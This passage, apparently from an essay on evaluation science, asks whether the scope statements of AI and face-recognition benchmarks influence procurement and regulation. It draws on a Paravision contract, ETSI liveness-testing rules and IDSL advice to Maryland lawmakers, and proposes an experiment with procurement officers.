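Scores probably influence decisions. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) cites uses of static benchmarks in marketing, deployment criteria, procurement guidelines and policy debates. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that the gap between what companies test and what they claim is leading to misguided policy and investment decisions. It advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

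None of this shows that anyone changed a decision after reading a scope statement. In October 2026, seven months after Paravision's announcement, the US State Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $6.5 million. The records don't specify which products the department bought, according to *US State Department awards Paravision up to $6.5M for digital identity assurance* (Kimery, 2026), so they can't show whether the rally's result affected the award, let alone whether its scope did.

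Regulators provide somewhat better evidence. ETSI requires separate tests for presentation and injection attacks, as we would expect if it had noticed that the liveness standard's scope statement excludes injection. But ETSI could have learned about injection from security agencies or fraud cases, so its rules don't show that the scope statement led to this requirement.

In 2022 IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the DHS test facility, advised Maryland lawmakers on buying face recognition. It recommended using NIST's results to choose the first candidates, testing them with images and groups of people like those in the intended use, and only then selecting a vendor. This advice is sensible and gives the leaderboard a suitably limited role, but it isn't evidence that buyers follow it.

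Researchers could test the effect of coverage statements by showing procurement officers the same ranking with and without the statements, then comparing which products the officers chose and which further tests they requested.
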